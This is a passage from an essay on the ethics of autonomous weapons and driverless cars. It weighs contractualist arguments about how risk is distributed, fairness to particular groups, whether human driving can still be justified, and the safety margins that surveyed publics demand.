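Simpson and Müller reply that civilians do gain from the use of robots in war, because they would otherwise face human soldiers. They compare the robots to a dam that a council builds in a valley that often floods. The villagers face a new risk that the dam will burst, but they are better off if it is less likely to drown them than the floods were. Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions for using the robots. The risk to noncombatants must be lower than an all-human force would pose, and it must be as low as technologically feasible. Using a robot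 that met both conditions might still be wrong for other reasons, such as making war more likely.

The weakness of the analogy is that the council doesn't cause the floods, whereas the attacking country is responsible for both the soldiers and the robots. Sparrow makes a similar point about consent, discussing a claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's operations, which were more destructive. He considers such consent coerced because the civilians are choosing between two threats to their lives. They may be rational to prefer the robot, but their preference doesn't justify the attack.

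He is right that a forced choice can't authorise a war. But if the war is just and soldiers would otherwise do the fighting, the civilians still have a strong reason to want the safer robots instead. If the government would otherwise have stayed at peace, the robots make them worse off. The contractualist defence therefore applies in war only to operations that would have happened anyway.

### Fewer victims, but different ones

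Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint kill ten civilians a year, mostly drivers who fail to slow down. Robots replace the soldiers and kill four a year, mostly farm workers carrying long tools. Deaths fall by 60%, but the robots kill some farm workers who would otherwise have lived.

Whether the farm workers have a special complaint depends partly on whether something singled them out beforehand. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) imagines a government that can save millions of people only by releasing a hazard over Florida or California. A man called Bob Johnson would lose his leg if it were released over Florida, and exactly one of forty million people would die if it were released over California. In one version, the person who would die has a genetic predisposition, but nobody knows who has it. In another, a roulette wheel determines the victim at random.

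Steuwer argues that the government should choose Florida because the person with the predisposition faces certain death and so has a stronger complaint than Bob. With the roulette wheel, nobody faces more than a one in forty million chance of death, so the government may choose California.

A robot that makes random errors is like the roulette wheel. If it lowers everyone's risk, nobody can object beforehand. A robot that mistakes a particular tool for a rifle is more like the genetic case, because it puts people who carry that tool in greater danger even before anyone discovers the fault. Those people can object even if the average death rate is low, so developers should look for such patterns before anyone uses the weapon.

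### Safer on average, worse for one group

Simpson and Müller use a population of 20 million to compare four policies for reducing a risk. They take the first two from the philosopher James Lenman and add the other two.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
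| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe than if the government did nothing. If those million were cyclists, F would describe driverless cars that reduced deaths overall by protecting passengers at cyclists' expense. The sufficiency premise permits F. Simpson and Müller consider it objectionable, because it increases the risk to some people for the sake of others. (Waymo's cars don't seem to do this, since they have injured far fewer cyclists than human drivers would have.)

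Policy G is also unequal, but it raises nobody's risk. Simpson and Müller accept G unless H is available, because H is fairer. They think robots in war resemble G because one side's soldiers escape the danger, the other side's civilians face less of it, and the technology offers no alternative that would treat the two groups equally.

For cars, there is often a fairer alternative, because manufacturers can decide how their cars respond in an emergency. Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, imagines a driverless car that meets a bus in its lane on a cliff road. If the car keeps going, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance that the bus goes over the cliff and all 31 people aboard die, or about 28 expected deaths. If the car instead drives into the cliff wall, its one occupant has a 10% chance of dying,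 and the bus is almost certain to be safe.

A fleet of driverless cars that always protected their own occupants could still cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Berkey objects that the early users would probably be wealthier, so poorer people in ordinary cars would bear more of the remaining risk. That prediction may be wrong, especially if driverless taxis become cheap. Even if it is, a company whose cars are safer on average than human drivers still has to justify protecting its customers at the expense of everyone else on the road.

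### Safer per use, but used more often

Even if robots kill fewer civilians per operation than soldiers do, total civilian deaths can rise if commanders order many more operations. The premise that doing better than humans is enough doesn't apply to the extra operations, because the robots aren't replacing soldiers in them, so those operations have to be justified by what they achieve.

The benefits of extra driverless taxi rides may justify the added risk. One might take a blind passenger to a friend's house, and societies already accept some additional risk for new kinds of transport. An extra air strike, however, has to be lawful and necessary in itself. It can't be justified on the grounds that a human crew would have killed more people, because no human crew would have flown it.

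Simpson and Müller's first condition should therefore apply to a civilian's risk over the whole war, not to the risk from each operation.

### Safer than people who could have been trained

Warner and colleagues found that the soldiers they studied reported much less misconduct after a short ethics training session. A robot that behaved better than untrained soldiers but worse than trained ones would satisfy the sufficiency premise if it replaced the untrained ones. An army could then neglect its soldiers' training and use their bad record to justify sending robots.

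Simpson and Müller's conditions rest on the principle that anyone who imposes a risk on others must take all reasonable precautions to protect each person affected. They apply this to the design of robots, but it should also apply to soldiers' training, and a short training session takes little effort. The robot should therefore have to do better than soldiers who have had all the training the army could reasonably give them. Likewise, before a company compares an AI agent with clerks whose work nobody checks, it should consider checking the clerks' work.

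The training has to be a real option, though. If an operation must start tomorrow and only untrained troops are available, civilians will be safer with the robots. Sending the robots may then be the right choice, even though the army should have trained its soldiers earlier.

### When human driving becomes hard to justify

Sparrow and Howard argue that once driverless cars pose less risk to other people than human drivers do, it will be wrong for people to drive, and human drivers will be "the moral equivalent of drunk robots". People may risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to endanger others without consent, which is why the public supports laws against drunk driving. Anyone who still drives will then be endangering others unnecessarily.

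They expect the law to follow, perhaps after someone injured in a crash sues a driver for not using a safer automated system. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion and supports eventually banning the sale of ordinary cars, provided driverless ones are safer and cost about the same.

Waymo's injury figures suggest that its cars are already safer than the average driver on the streets they use. But Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that a small share of young or reckless drivers cause most fatal crashes, so a car could be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than most drivers. A careful driver who let that car drive instead would put others at greater risk.

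In an article sent to Australia's transport regulator as part of Monash University's *Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems* (2018), the philosophers Sparrow and Howard explain that consequentialists would introduce driverless cars as soon as doing so reduced total deaths. Followers of Kant, who object to trading one person's safety for another's, might wait until the cars were safer than most drivers, or even the best. Sparrow and Howard think governments should lean towards the consequentialist answer on public health. They also expect that cars will soon go from being safer than the average driver to being safer than the best one.

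If so, they are right that driving for pleasure on a busy street will become hard to defend. Someone who can't afford a driverless car, or lives where none is available, will still have a good excuse. The law already tolerates some avoidable danger to others. Lower speed limits would save lives too, as Sparrow and Howard point out, but governments don't always impose them.

### How much safer the public wants cars to be

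*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in China and found that they wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) compared those answers with 549 from South Korea.

The researchers asked each person about either self-driving or human-driven cars, so nobody compared the two directly. Participants rated levels of risk, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, from "never accept" to "fully accept". The researchers then calculated how much safer self-driving cars had to be than human-driven cars for the same share of people to accept them.

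| Type of harm | Times as safe, South Korea | Times as safe, China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe by that measure (1 ÷ 0.18). That is better than either country's figure for injuries. But Americans may want a different margin, and nobody can yet show a fivefold reduction in deaths.

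People's answers also don't match the risks they live with. Half of the South Korean participants would accept a risk from human driving of about 1 death per 100,000 people a year, but the actual rate was 8.5. In China, the actual rate was about 90 times what half of the participants would accept. People probably tolerate more danger than they call acceptable because they need to travel. The ratio between the risks they say they would accept from self-driving and human-driven cars is therefore more informative than either risk alone.

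In a later experiment, the researchers asked 292 students at a Chinese university to imagine taking a taxi that was as safe as the average human driver. Some imagined a taxi driven by a person, and others a self-driving one. Students were less willing to accept the risk of the self-driving taxi because they trusted it less, rather than because they feared it more.

Many people think they drive better than average, so a car that is "safer than the average driver" may sound less safe to them than driving themselves. Some may be right, because a few very dangerous drivers raise the average risk. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) cites a 2019 study in which most people rated their own driving as better than average, and a 2024 study in which people preferred less automation for themselves than for others because they were confident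 in their own driving.

A low opinion of other drivers could make people think better of AI drivers. Rafe and Das tested this using an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults. Although their paper's title includes the word "deterioration", they measured how serious people considered local problems such as speeding and phone use, not whether people thought driving had got worse.

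Among people with similar attitudes to AI in general, those who were more concerned about local driving rated AI drivers slightly higher, by 0.037 points on a four-point scale for each unit of concern. But concerned people also tended to be less enthusiastic about AI, which reduced the total effect to 0.012 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The corresponding effect on ratings of AI as a news writer was nearly twice as large as for driving, which bad driving can't easily explain. These results are very weak evidence that dangerous roads make people favour driverless cars.

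### Bias or a margin for doubt

Demanding that a machine be several times safer than people can be a sensible response to uncertain evidence, though it can also look like prejudice. According to Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?*, Koopman suggests requiring self-driving cars to be about ten times safer than the average human driver, because the methods for checking their safety aren't reliable enough. A car that appears ten times safer might be only twice as safe.

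A fleet's low crash rate can be due to chance, so it must beat the human rate by some margin before anyone can be confident that it is safer. The upper limits used for Waymo's fatal crashes show how large that margin must be. After one crash, the 95% upper limit on a fleet's crash rate is 4.7 times the observed rate. After ten crashes it is 1.7 times, and after 100 it is about 1.2 times. A fleet with a single serious crash must therefore look nearly five times safer than people, which is close to what the Chinese and South Korean participants wanted. With 100 crashes, a rate about 15% below the human one is enough.

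If people still demand a fivefold margin at that point, chance can't be the reason. They may reasonably worry about new software, unfamiliar cities, or faults that every car shares, since a long record elsewhere is little evidence about those. Dislike of machines is a weaker reason when other people's lives are at stake. If a regulator waits for cars that are five times safer when the available cars are reliably twice as safe, people will die in crashes that the available cars would have prevented.

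The taxi experiment doesn't settle whether the students were biased, because those who distrusted the self-driving taxi may have doubted the claim that it was as safe as an average driver. A more informative experiment would tell some people that a car had driven a million miles and others that it had driven a billion, with the same crash rate. If the second group demanded a smaller safety margin, that would suggest doubt about the evidence. If both groups demanded the same margin, dislike of the machine would be a more likely explanation.

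Autonomous weapons leave more room for doubt, because armies control most of the evidence. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* proposes that opponents of a ban should have to show that the weapons can comply with the laws of war, while supporters of a ban should have to prove their other objections. This division is fair, since outsiders can't test a weapon they have no access to. The margin of safety is also harder to set fairly for weapons than for cars. People who answer surveys about driverless cars will share the road with them, whereas the civilians most at risk from an autonomous weapon usually have no say in the decisions of the government that deploys it.
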